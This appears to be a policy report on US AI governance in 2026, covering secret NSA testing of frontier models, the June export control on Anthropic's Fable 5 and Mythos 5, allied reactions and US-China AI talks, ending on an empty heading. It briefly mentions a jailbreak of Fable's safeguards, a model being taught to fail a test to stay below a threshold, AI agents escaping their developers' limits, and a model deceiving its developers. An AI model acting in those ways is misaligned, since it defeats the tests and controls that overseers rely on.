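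State laws in California, New York and Illinois instead use computing power to define which models they cover, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). Developers can calculate this before training starts, so they know which rules will apply. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and an efficient model might be good at hacking while staying below the limit. The NSA's test measures the dangerous ability itself, but Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know beforehand whether a model will qualify and will have no chance to comment on the criteria.

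Section 3 ends by stating that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, clearance or permit for new models. This limit applies only to Section 3, so officials keep their other legal powers, and ten days later the government used an export control against two Anthropic models. The order also gives companies no rights they can enforce in court, so a developer that disputes the NSA's decision cannot sue under the order.

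The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary system will have gaps if major developers refuse to take part. Ropes & Gray expects companies to face pressure to join, since those that stay out risk their reputations as competitors take part. After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, few developers would assume they can refuse the government without consequences.

Section 2 also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which became GOLD EAGLE, a Treasury-led body in which agencies and companies check reported flaws and speed up repairs. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, a White House official said that GOLD EAGLE would use models such as Mythos to find flaws. The clearinghouse is the part of the order most likely to make people safer quickly, including foreigners who use the same software. But the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically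 asked for money to run it in 2027.

### What became secret

The order classified the test from the beginning, and officials then decided to keep the surrounding rules private too. On 3 August 2026, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the voluntary framework was finished, but the official who confirmed this would not describe it. Technology companies went to Washington the next day to review it. Fortune reporter Forlini (2026) wrote that the White House had no plans to make it public. Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called that decision "baffling" and said the country couldn't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

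According to leaked details reported by Fortune (2026), the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national-security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies are to submit nearly finished models for review by officials from several agencies.

If the report is right, the framework doesn't apply to models with openly published weights. The Hoover group had wanted developers to have those models tested before release. Officials may have left them out because early access for trusted partners makes little sense when everyone will soon be able to download the model. That is a reason to skip early access for partners, but the government would still benefit from testing the model before release. Smaller and open-source developers worry instead that customers will come to see the closed models as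 government-approved.

Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued them on 1 September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that officials are applying the framework "in secret, pursuant to unknown legal authorities". *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) claims that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products. The order gives officials no such power, although a company might find it hard to ignore their objections.

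The White House replied that national-security tests could contain classified information. A spokesperson said that officials were not obliged to "broadcast" unclassified material, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents.

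The most detailed account of the refusal is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Bot Mutiny is a little-known website, so the details need caution, but it describes a letter and index dated 30 October that Protect Democracy posted. The government found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would not release any. They include the seven-page framework and a draft of the executive order from May. The draft is the only record the government cited on its legal authority.

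The other 28 are emails and a letter telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access. The government said it had drawn the partners from the companies' confidential customer lists, which suggests that developers propose customers and officials approve them. The earliest message is dated 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were apparently approving partners before they had finished the rules for doing so.

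CAISI has also stopped publishing its own work. The Wall Street Journal reported in June that Cairncross and other officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out the order. The Journal's sources were unnamed, so the instruction remains unconfirmed. The halt itself is better established, and it outlasted the 60 days. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* found that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had been asking why since August.

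| Information | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Text of the executive order | Public |
| Test and threshold for covered frontier models | Classified |
| Text of the framework | The government refuses to release it, citing national security, a 2015 law on sharing cyber information, and the privacy of internal advice |
| Names of trusted partners | The government refuses to release them, citing national security, the 2015 law and commercial confidentiality |
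| CAISI's assessments of models | CAISI no longer publishes them |

### How much of the secrecy is justified

A realistic hacking test may contain working attacks or unpatched flaws. Publishing it would help attackers and might reveal what the NSA can do. A developer with a copy of the questions could train its model on the answers, or teach the model to fail often enough to stay below the threshold. These are good reasons to keep the test itself secret.

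Companies may also be more honest in private. No developer wants competitors to study a version of its model without safeguards. But CAISI was already getting such versions while it still published assessments, so companies did not need complete secrecy to cooperate. CAISI could keep a company's technical details confidential and still tell the public how capable the model was.

The case for hiding the framework is much weaker. Knowing the rule about when to submit a model wouldn't help anyone hack, and a voluntary scheme works better if every developer can read the terms. Whether to name the trusted partners is a harder question. Thieves who knew which hospital or bank had early access to a powerful model would know where to try to steal it, or whose password to use to get into it. The government could avoid that problem by publishing the criteria for choosing partners without the names.

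Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders know about the software bugs in the international network's joint hacking tests because the testers published them, and the NSA's test could have similar faults. Tests can also miss an agent's mistakes. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that an agent may book the right flight but make a serious mistake along the way. A tester would notice the mistake only by reading every step, so outsiders could not find it from a published score alone.

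Tech Policy Press contrasts the order with the approval of medicines and cars, where officials publish their criteria and courts or independent experts can eventually examine the records. The comparison is imperfect because AI test results, unlike crash-test results, could help someone cause harm, but it is still useful for the parts of the system that hold no dangerous information. The Congressional Research Service warns that the new arrangement also creates a security risk, because federal computers that hold sensitive details about many models are an attractive target for attackers.

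Allies lose a way to check American claims. If the NSA doesn't designate a model, a foreign government can't tell whether the model is harmless, fell just short of a secret threshold or was never tested. Britain's institute still publishes its own cyber results, which shows that evaluators can report a model's abilities without disclosing attacks. Ropes & Gray also warns that foreign governments may object if their developers submit unreleased models to an American intelligence agency. Mistral, for instance, would have to give the NSA early access to one of France's most valuable technologies. If such companies don't take part, the United States will learn less about foreign models, and other countries will have more reason to build separate testing systems.

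In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. She proposes that research centres that work for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, while federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with cyber security experience, and they don't depend on money from AI developers.

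This would probably improve the test, though it would take some time and money. It would provide less independence than Liu implies, because the centres she names already work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could find a technical mistake, but they would be poorly placed to challenge the policy, and neither the public nor allied governments would see their findings.

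Liu also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A rule might cover any company that runs a regional power grid. Access to the strongest models is valuable, and without public criteria a rejected company can't tell whether officials judged it a security risk or favoured a competitor. Publishing the criteria would reveal almost nothing useful to an attacker, and it would help even if officials ignored the rest of her advice.

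### Self-policing and the Super Intelligence Force

By September 2026, most of the incidents that worried the public involved loss of control, which the classified test does not cover. Several AI agents had escaped the limits their developers set. On 29 September, Trump and executives from six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and he asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". An Associated Press report from that month, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, says the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

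An external auditor could provide some oversight if the company it audits could not control its work. The Associated Press noted in November that companies can limit what evaluators see and stop using them. By then, the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights group that studies technology, asked what role government testing has if the largest companies are also setting up or hiring their own evaluators. Government testers could check the auditors' work, but only if they had access to the same models and permission to report what they found.

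Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force, using his preferred term for AI, and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Another member is Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic. Trump said the force would keep the United States dominant in AI. According to the White House, he has also asked his council of science and technology advisers for a report on the risks. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, sees the appointments as a way to make model safety a national-security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion. He worries that consumer protection, privacy and civil rights will get less attention.

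CAISI has again been renamed, this time as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre belongs to the Commerce Department. Critics fear that political appointees could soften its findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to Trump could bring it more influence and money.

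The money has not yet arrived, and the centre's budget is still about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The director who signed the May agreements resigned after a few months. He has no permanent replacement, and the head of NIST runs the centre in addition to his main job.

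## The June 2026 export control on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary testing system. Ten days later his Commerce Department used an export control, which is compulsory, to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, this was the first known American use of export control law against a particular frontier model. The control lasted 18 days and applied to Britain, Canada and the European Union just as it did to China.

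### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public, with safeguards that block many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, for defensive security work. American and British government testers had tried to break Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the release.

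At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, said the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to respond (Key, 2026, *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working.

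The Commerce Department did not publish the letter, so the public had to rely on Anthropic's description and anonymous officials for four days, until Bloomberg published the text on 16 June. In a passage reproduced by News Times (2026), Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model to "any destination worldwide" or to a foreign person anywhere. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order came with a threat of criminal charges (PYMNTS, *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*).

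Lutnick relaxed the control in a second letter on 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and its own foreign staff. Every organisation on the list was American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable, so for four days only the version with fewer safeguards was back in use. This makes some sense if officials trusted the listed organisations more than they trusted the safeguards.

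The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026), probably using the word in a different sense than safety researchers do.

### Why the government acted

The dates and letters are well documented, but the reason for the order is not. An administration official told Axios that another company had found a way around Mythos's safeguards, and that the government had asked Anthropic to pause the release without success (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, gave a slightly different account the next day. He said the problem was in Fable, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called it minor and refused to fix it.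 Sacks also claimed that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

Anthropic later confirmed that the warning came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. But Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. In its own tests, several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same software flaws that Amazon reported Fable had found. Every model Anthropic tried could also reproduce the one exploit demonstrated in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that at least one outside security researcher who saw the work also objected to calling it a jailbreak.

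Albergotti (2026) gave a third account in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reporting that officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The report relies on one unnamed person, and Anthropic said the White House never raised the matter in their talks.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments, so outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the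 truth.

The way the dispute ended supports the Amazon explanation. The government lifted the control after Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which Anthropic says blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases. A better filter on Fable would have done nothing about a Chinese group that already had Mythos. But Lutnick's second letter also mentioned "diversion risks", the danger that a product will reach people who should not have it, so officials may have worried about both the reported method and the Chinese group.

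Some observers suspected that the control was revenge for Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, publicly celebrated the control, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Sacks denied any connection. The quick settlement makes revenge an unlikely main motive, though the earlier quarrel may have made both sides less patient.

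### When using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department controls exports of goods and technical information under a 2018 law and related regulations. The controls also cover some transfers that never cross a border. If a company in California shows a controlled design to a German engineer in its own office, this legally counts as an export to Germany, because the engineer could take the knowledge home or pass it on. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". Transfers to American citizens and permanent residents are exempt from this rule.

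New export rules normally take time, and the public may get a chance to comment. But the department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company alone, effective immediately. Kessler told Congress that such letters don't necessarily go through the review by other departments that licence applications receive, and this one did not. The government had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

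These rules are a poor fit for a model that people use over the internet, because its users never receive the model itself. The table is based on the assumption that the letter validly placed both models under control.

| What happens | What the foreign person gets | Is it an export? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic sends a copy of the weights to London | The whole model | Yes |
| A French engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco works directly with the weights | The controlled technology | Probably, as a deemed export to France |
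| A French customer in New York asks the model a question | An answer | Doubtful |
| A customer in Paris asks the same question | An answer | Doubtful |
| The model tells that customer how to build a cyber tool that is itself under control | Information the rules may cover | Arguably |

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why using the model may not count as an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and in 2016 the Commerce Department said that potential access alone isn't a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Someone who types a question into Fable doesn't see its weights, design or source code.

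The government's best reply is that a rival can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The law review article compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, which is possible but laborious. The rules on deemed exports don't cover that version, so the comparison helps Anthropic's case on the wording of the rules. It is less convincing as a reason not to worry about distillation, which works well enough that companies complain about it.

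In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law didn't clearly cover such use. The letter had other legal weaknesses. One of the provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, yet he restricted citizens of every foreign country. He also didn't identify any military-intelligence use that the models would help with. Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for software that is already widely available.

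Rozenshtein, a law professor who wrote before the letter became public, considered the legal framework at least plausible, and more plausible than the Pentagon's case for calling Anthropic a supply chain risk. The later Harvard article, written with access to the letter's text, gave a more sceptical assessment. Sanctions law would not have been an easy substitute, because Congress has barred its use against "informational materials".

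An American customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Lutnick lifted the control a week later, which gave the company most of what it wanted but did not settle whether answering a foreigner's question is an export.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

American officials had faced a similar problem with encryption, software that scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. For much of the 1990s they restricted exports of strong encryption, and American companies sold weaker versions abroad. Programmers challenged the restrictions in court, arguing that code was a form of speech. The government lifted most of them in 2000. Hoefer concludes from this that the state can control intangible code, but the episode also shows that this control is hard to maintain once foreigners can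 get the same thing elsewhere.

William Reinsch, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict American controls led buyers to accept inferior products from elsewhere and gave other countries a reason to develop their own. His examples include encryption, night-vision equipment, communications satellites and semiconductors.

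Users kept their own copies of encryption programs, and the US government could not take them back. Anthropic keeps Fable's weights and can end access everywhere within hours, so export controls on a hosted model work much better at first than those on encryption did. Foreign programmers could also write good encryption from published mathematics at little cost, while building a rival to Mythos takes an enormous amount of computing power. Allies therefore had less to fear from the encryption controls, and they could still buy the weaker version. In June 2026 they lost access to Mythos and also to Fable, the version with extra safeguards.

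### How allies responded

The European Commission was the first to react publicly. On 14 June its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, accepted that the new models raised serious cyber security concerns but said measures against them "should not be discriminatory against partners". He also called the episode a further reason for Europe to strengthen its "technological sovereignty", meaning its ability to manage without foreign suppliers (Foo and Bayer, 2026, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*).

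The EU had a particular grievance because Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the order took that access away within days. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported that the order cut off ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, among other bodies. The Commission then had to ask the American government for access it had already obtained from Anthropic.

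City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, relying on the Telegraph, reported that the office of Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had spent days lobbying Washington for an exemption. A source put the chance of special treatment at zero. Both reports rely on unnamed people, but later events supported them, since no British organisation was on the list of 26 June and Britain got Fable back on the same day as everyone else. Britain's help with the work did not earn it an exception, just as it had not with atomic secrets in 1946. Key compares the situation to Britain's Trident nuclear force, which depends on American support, except that Britain could be locked out of AI altogether.

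Jade Leung, Starmer's AI adviser, predicted in her 2019 doctoral thesis, which Key quotes, that states would restrict AI companies for national-security reasons, "particularly in the form of tools such as export controls".

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be at fault if it failed to "build out and diversify" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). The control gave him a new argument for his existing policy of trying to double Canada's exports to countries other than the United States.

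The leaders of the G7 met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, without China. Several of them discussed a "trusted partners" scheme with Lutnick, under which chosen countries or companies would get the most advanced American models, according to diplomats in Michael West Media's *G7 debate trusted partners access to cutting-edge US AI* (2026). President Macron then led a session with the heads of AI companies, including Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The leaders also agreed to share data and develop common standards for assessing AI models, according to Bitter's *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (2026).

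The United Arab Emirates, which hosts American-backed data centres, also asked for a role in shaping the controls. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, said in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) that trusted partners should help set the standards for controlling such technology "rather than having something that gets imposed".

In the last week of June, while the control still covered Fable, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the AI supply chain, including critical minerals. Governments rarely negotiate such agreements in two weeks, so they had probably decided to join before the control was imposed, but they did not reverse that decision. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments would join Pax Silica, work with American companies where they could and "build around what we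 can't".

Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, warned against seeing the order as a "kill switch" aimed at Europe, and acknowledged in *The Anthropic episode* that it might reflect a legitimate security concern. He is probably right about the intention, since the letter named no ally and Americans lost access too. But losing access does the same harm to a hospital or bank that depends on a model, whether or not its government was the target.

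### Whether the control was justified

Hoefer distinguishes two ways of deciding when to control a model. A government can ask whether the model lets adversaries do something they could not already do with other tools, or it can control any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models have that ability too.

If Anthropic's tests were sound, the order looks like a mistake by the first standard, because a foreign hacker who lost Fable could have found the same flaws with a Chinese model. Supporters can appeal to the second standard and argue that a government that waits for proof may act too late, since nobody can take back an ability after it has spread. This argument deserves more weight than Anthropic gave it, particularly in the first days, when officials had a warning from a credible source and little time to check it. The official who spoke to Axios on 12 June said the model should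 stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic had limited the first version of Mythos for much the same reason.

But nearly every frontier model has some dangerous ability, so the second standard could justify controlling almost all of them. Officials may also come to favor it because it is easier to apply, as Hoefer points out. Finding out what an adversary can already do requires up-to-date knowledge of models around the world.

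Even a strong case for acting quickly would not have justified this particular order. If Fable's safeguards were faulty, an American criminal could get around them as easily as a foreign one, while a British engineer defending a power company was no threat to anyone. Restricting foreigners makes much more sense as a way to prevent spying or distillation than as a response to a faulty safeguard. The obvious response to a fault is to withdraw the product from everyone until the company fixes it. The order had roughly that effect, but only because Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from the rest. Key quotes Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, who argued that officials knew this would happen and had created a licensing system without openly adopting one.

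The security label gave the government a fast, powerful tool designed for a different problem. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, with clear standards and technical evidence. Such a law could have treated Canadian and American hospitals alike.

The harm to safety research is easier to see than the benefit. Rozenshtein warned that the order could keep some of Anthropic's own researchers away from the model they needed to repair. Officials apparently recognized this, because the letter of 26 June restored access for the company's foreign staff, though not for foreign safety institutes. Chatham House argued that shutting out these institutes and other allies would weaken the evidence governments need in a shared emergency, such as an AI-driven financial crash. Britain's institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards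 before release, would have been a natural choice to check the repair.

The order's unpredictability did further damage. CEPA, a Washington think tank, objected that the government had disabled a model within a day of a company's complaint, although government testers had reviewed the model before launch. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House foreign affairs committee, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Allies had no way to plan for such an order or to know how to avoid another. The disruption was small because Fable had been available for only three days. A similar order a year after release, when companies had built the model into their systems, would be far more disruptive.

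Critics also expected the order to help America's competitors. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summed up the message to other countries as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argued that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading. Open-weight Chinese models appeal to customers because a US order can't take away a model they have already downloaded. But the 18-day interruption was too short to show whether buyers switched, and Mythos had no foreign equivalent. Reinsch concedes that the opposite policy also has drawbacks, since technology sold worldwide will eventually reach Russia and China.

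### What remained after July

The government gained some cooperation while keeping its power to control exports. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence terms or the list of approved organisations at any time. Kessler told Congress that AI companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route in Trump's executive order. That threat makes the voluntary system closer to compulsory than the order's text suggests.

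Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to share threat reports with them before publication, and to provide staff and computing power for government research. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed scale would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs and how easy it is to find. If governments adopted a similar scale, they would have a standard for deciding when to act, which Lutnick's letter lacked.

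These arrangements give the American government more oversight of the company, but foreign governments gained no equivalent. Anthropic resumed its plans to offer Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries, but it now coordinated with Washington on the foreign partners. The approval of individual customers also continued after the export control ended. The withheld messages about trusted partners reportedly begin the day before Lutnick sent his list, and they relate to the system that officials adopted in August.

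Anthropic has since put a successor on general sale, which it describes in *Claude Fable 5.2*. The government imposed other restrictions by request, without a licence requirement. DW reported that in late June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. In September, a White House request kept new models from Britain's institute for 17 days. After June, a company that received such a request had good reason to comply, and an ally could again lose access without having done anything wrong.

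In Europe the order strengthened an existing demand for independence. Politicians who agree on little else took it up, including Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, according to *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026). It is harder to show that the order led to new funding or laws. Bitter lists programmes worth hundreds of billions of dollars meant to reduce dependence on the United States, including the EU's InvestAI and France's PROQCIMA. But both predate the order. The EU announced InvestAI in February 2025, and PROQCIMA, which funds quantum computers, dates from 2024.

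The Commission was still trying to get Mythos. On 1 July Regnier said it looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic and was using an OpenAI cyber model in the meantime. He added that European legislation was "not up for negotiation".

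## Talks between the United States and China on AI risk

If treating AI as a security matter prevents cooperation, the effect should be strongest between the United States and China. Each sees the other as its main rival in AI, and the United States has aimed many of its restrictions at Chinese companies. China is not a member of the network of AI safety institutes, so the two governments have had to arrange their own talks. Since 2024 they have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons and to warn each other about AI incidents, but neither has accepted a limit on the AI it may build.

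### Geneva and Lima

AI first became a subject of a US-China summit in 2023, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). Shortly before Joe Biden met Xi Jinping near San Francisco that November, the South China Morning Post reported that the two leaders would promise to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads. In the end, they agreed only that their officials should talk about AI.

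American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation came from the National Security Council and the State Department, and the Chinese foreign ministry led China's. Afterwards the White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese government said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. The two governments issued no joint statement. Two months later China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

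Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Reaching agreement had taken a year, though neither government had much reason to oppose the commitment and the United States, Britain and France had made a similar one in 2022. The subject probably caused more difficulty than the commitment itself. China has far fewer warheads than the United States and has long avoided arms talks with it, so Chinese diplomats had reason to be wary of any joint text on nuclear weapons.

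The promise is also narrow. The statements that the two governments published covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, although Bucknall and colleagues describe the promise as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control systems too. An AI system could still read the radar data and report incoming missiles. The president would make the decision, but would have a few minutes to respond and would be relying on the system's report.

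### The incident channel of September 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng then set up a dialogue on AI in which each country could notify the other of threats. China's commerce ministry said the first session took place in the United States that September, during the eighth round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

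By 21 September, two days before Xi arrived for a state visit, Bessent had told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a hotline for AI incidents. They would continue the discussion in Shenzhen about two months later, according to 凤凰网's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). The presidents therefore mostly confirmed what trade negotiators had already settled.

Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that China and the United States had agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI-related incidents (*China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The White House announced both but called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It also said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree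 to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Xinhua didn't mention the term. In November Trump said that Xi liked it, but Chinese officials still spoke of artificial intelligence.

The difference in names could cause some confusion, because superintelligence, as the researchers define it, does not yet exist. The incidents that made a hotline look useful involved systems companies were already running.

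### What came out of Shenzhen

The two governments had promised another exchange in November. In a speech that month, Bessent said he expected them to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November during the annual summit of APEC, a group of Pacific economies. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* had described this meeting as the next round of talks on AI, so it may have been the promised exchange. Reports of the trip mention no separate session between officials and no exchange of testing methods, though either could have happened in private.

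The Chinese government said afterwards that both sides had pledged to cooperate more on AI (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The American claims went further. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

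| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Next meeting, as promised in September | By November | In November |
| Military AI, after Shenzhen | People must take part in major military decisions | AI must remain under human control, with no mention of military systems |
| Rules, after Shenzhen | "Joint guardrails" | More communication and coordination |

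The military agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent described the agreement in one interview as covering "any military decisions" and then "major" military operations. The second version would allow a great deal of autonomous fighting in smaller operations.

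The Czech news article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. Nobody has publicly answered this question, and neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

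Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that he supported the principle but warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments defined which decisions people must make. He said that the Chinese military wants AI partly to decide faster than its enemies, an advantage that a slow human check would reduce. The American military has similar reasons to resist such a check. Nine months before Shenzhen, the Pentagon had rejected Anthropic's ban on using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

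### Security language in Chinese texts

English-language reports give two versions of Xi's main remark on AI in Shenzhen. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that he wanted the two countries to guard against "safety risks". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's version, which uses "security risks". Both are good translations if Xi used ānquán, the Chinese word for both safety and security.

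The same word could cause misunderstandings about when to use the hotline. The September report in Chinese said the hotline would be for ānquán incidents involving AI. In Chinese law, a network ānquán incident is a cybersecurity incident, such as a hack or a data leak. Officials who think of AI incidents in the same way would expect a call about a stolen model or an intrusion, but might not expect one about a model that deceived its developers without breaking into anything. The English word "incident" doesn't specify which kind is meant either.

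National security is a broad category in Chinese official usage. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI ānquán in the national-security chapter of its reform plan. The passage also covers natural disasters, food and medicines, and workplace accidents, most of which Americans would leave to civilian regulators. A Chinese official's description of AI as a security matter is therefore weaker evidence of exceptional measures than the same description from an American official would be.

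Chinese texts also describe AI as a danger to everyone. In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which said that AI should always remain under human control. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that he repeated this idea to Trump in September 2026 and called for preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI. Beijing had used this language since at least 2023, so it did not result from Washington's recent turn to security language.

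In the 2023 initiative, China also objected to exclusive groups of countries and to the use of technological monopolies to disrupt the AI supply chain. Xi presented the initiative the day after the United States tightened its controls on exports of advanced chips.

### How chip controls affect the talks

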